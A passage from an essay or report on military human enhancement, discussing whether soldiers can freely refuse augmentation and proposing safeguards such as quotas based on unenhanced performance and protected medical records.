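A formal right to refuse is therefore not enough. The planners doubt that military personnel can easily give voluntary consent, because they tend to put orders before their own interests, and they ask whether refusing augmentation would mean disobeying a lawful command. Davis and colleagues add that refusal might damage a soldier's career. They also cite the first Additional Protocol, which bans medical procedures that a person's health does not require, even if the person consents. But that ban protects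 people in enemy hands or in detention, so it does little for an operator whose own commander offers a drug.

Armed forces could better protect operators' choice to refuse enhancement by basing quotas and shift lengths on what unenhanced operators can do, and by keeping medical records from promotion boards. The planners also warn that different levels of augmentation within a unit could cause resentment or suspicion, and that people with implants may need surgery when they leave the service. To make the choice real, a force would have to promise in advance to provide that care, and keep a worthwhile job open for anyone who refused.
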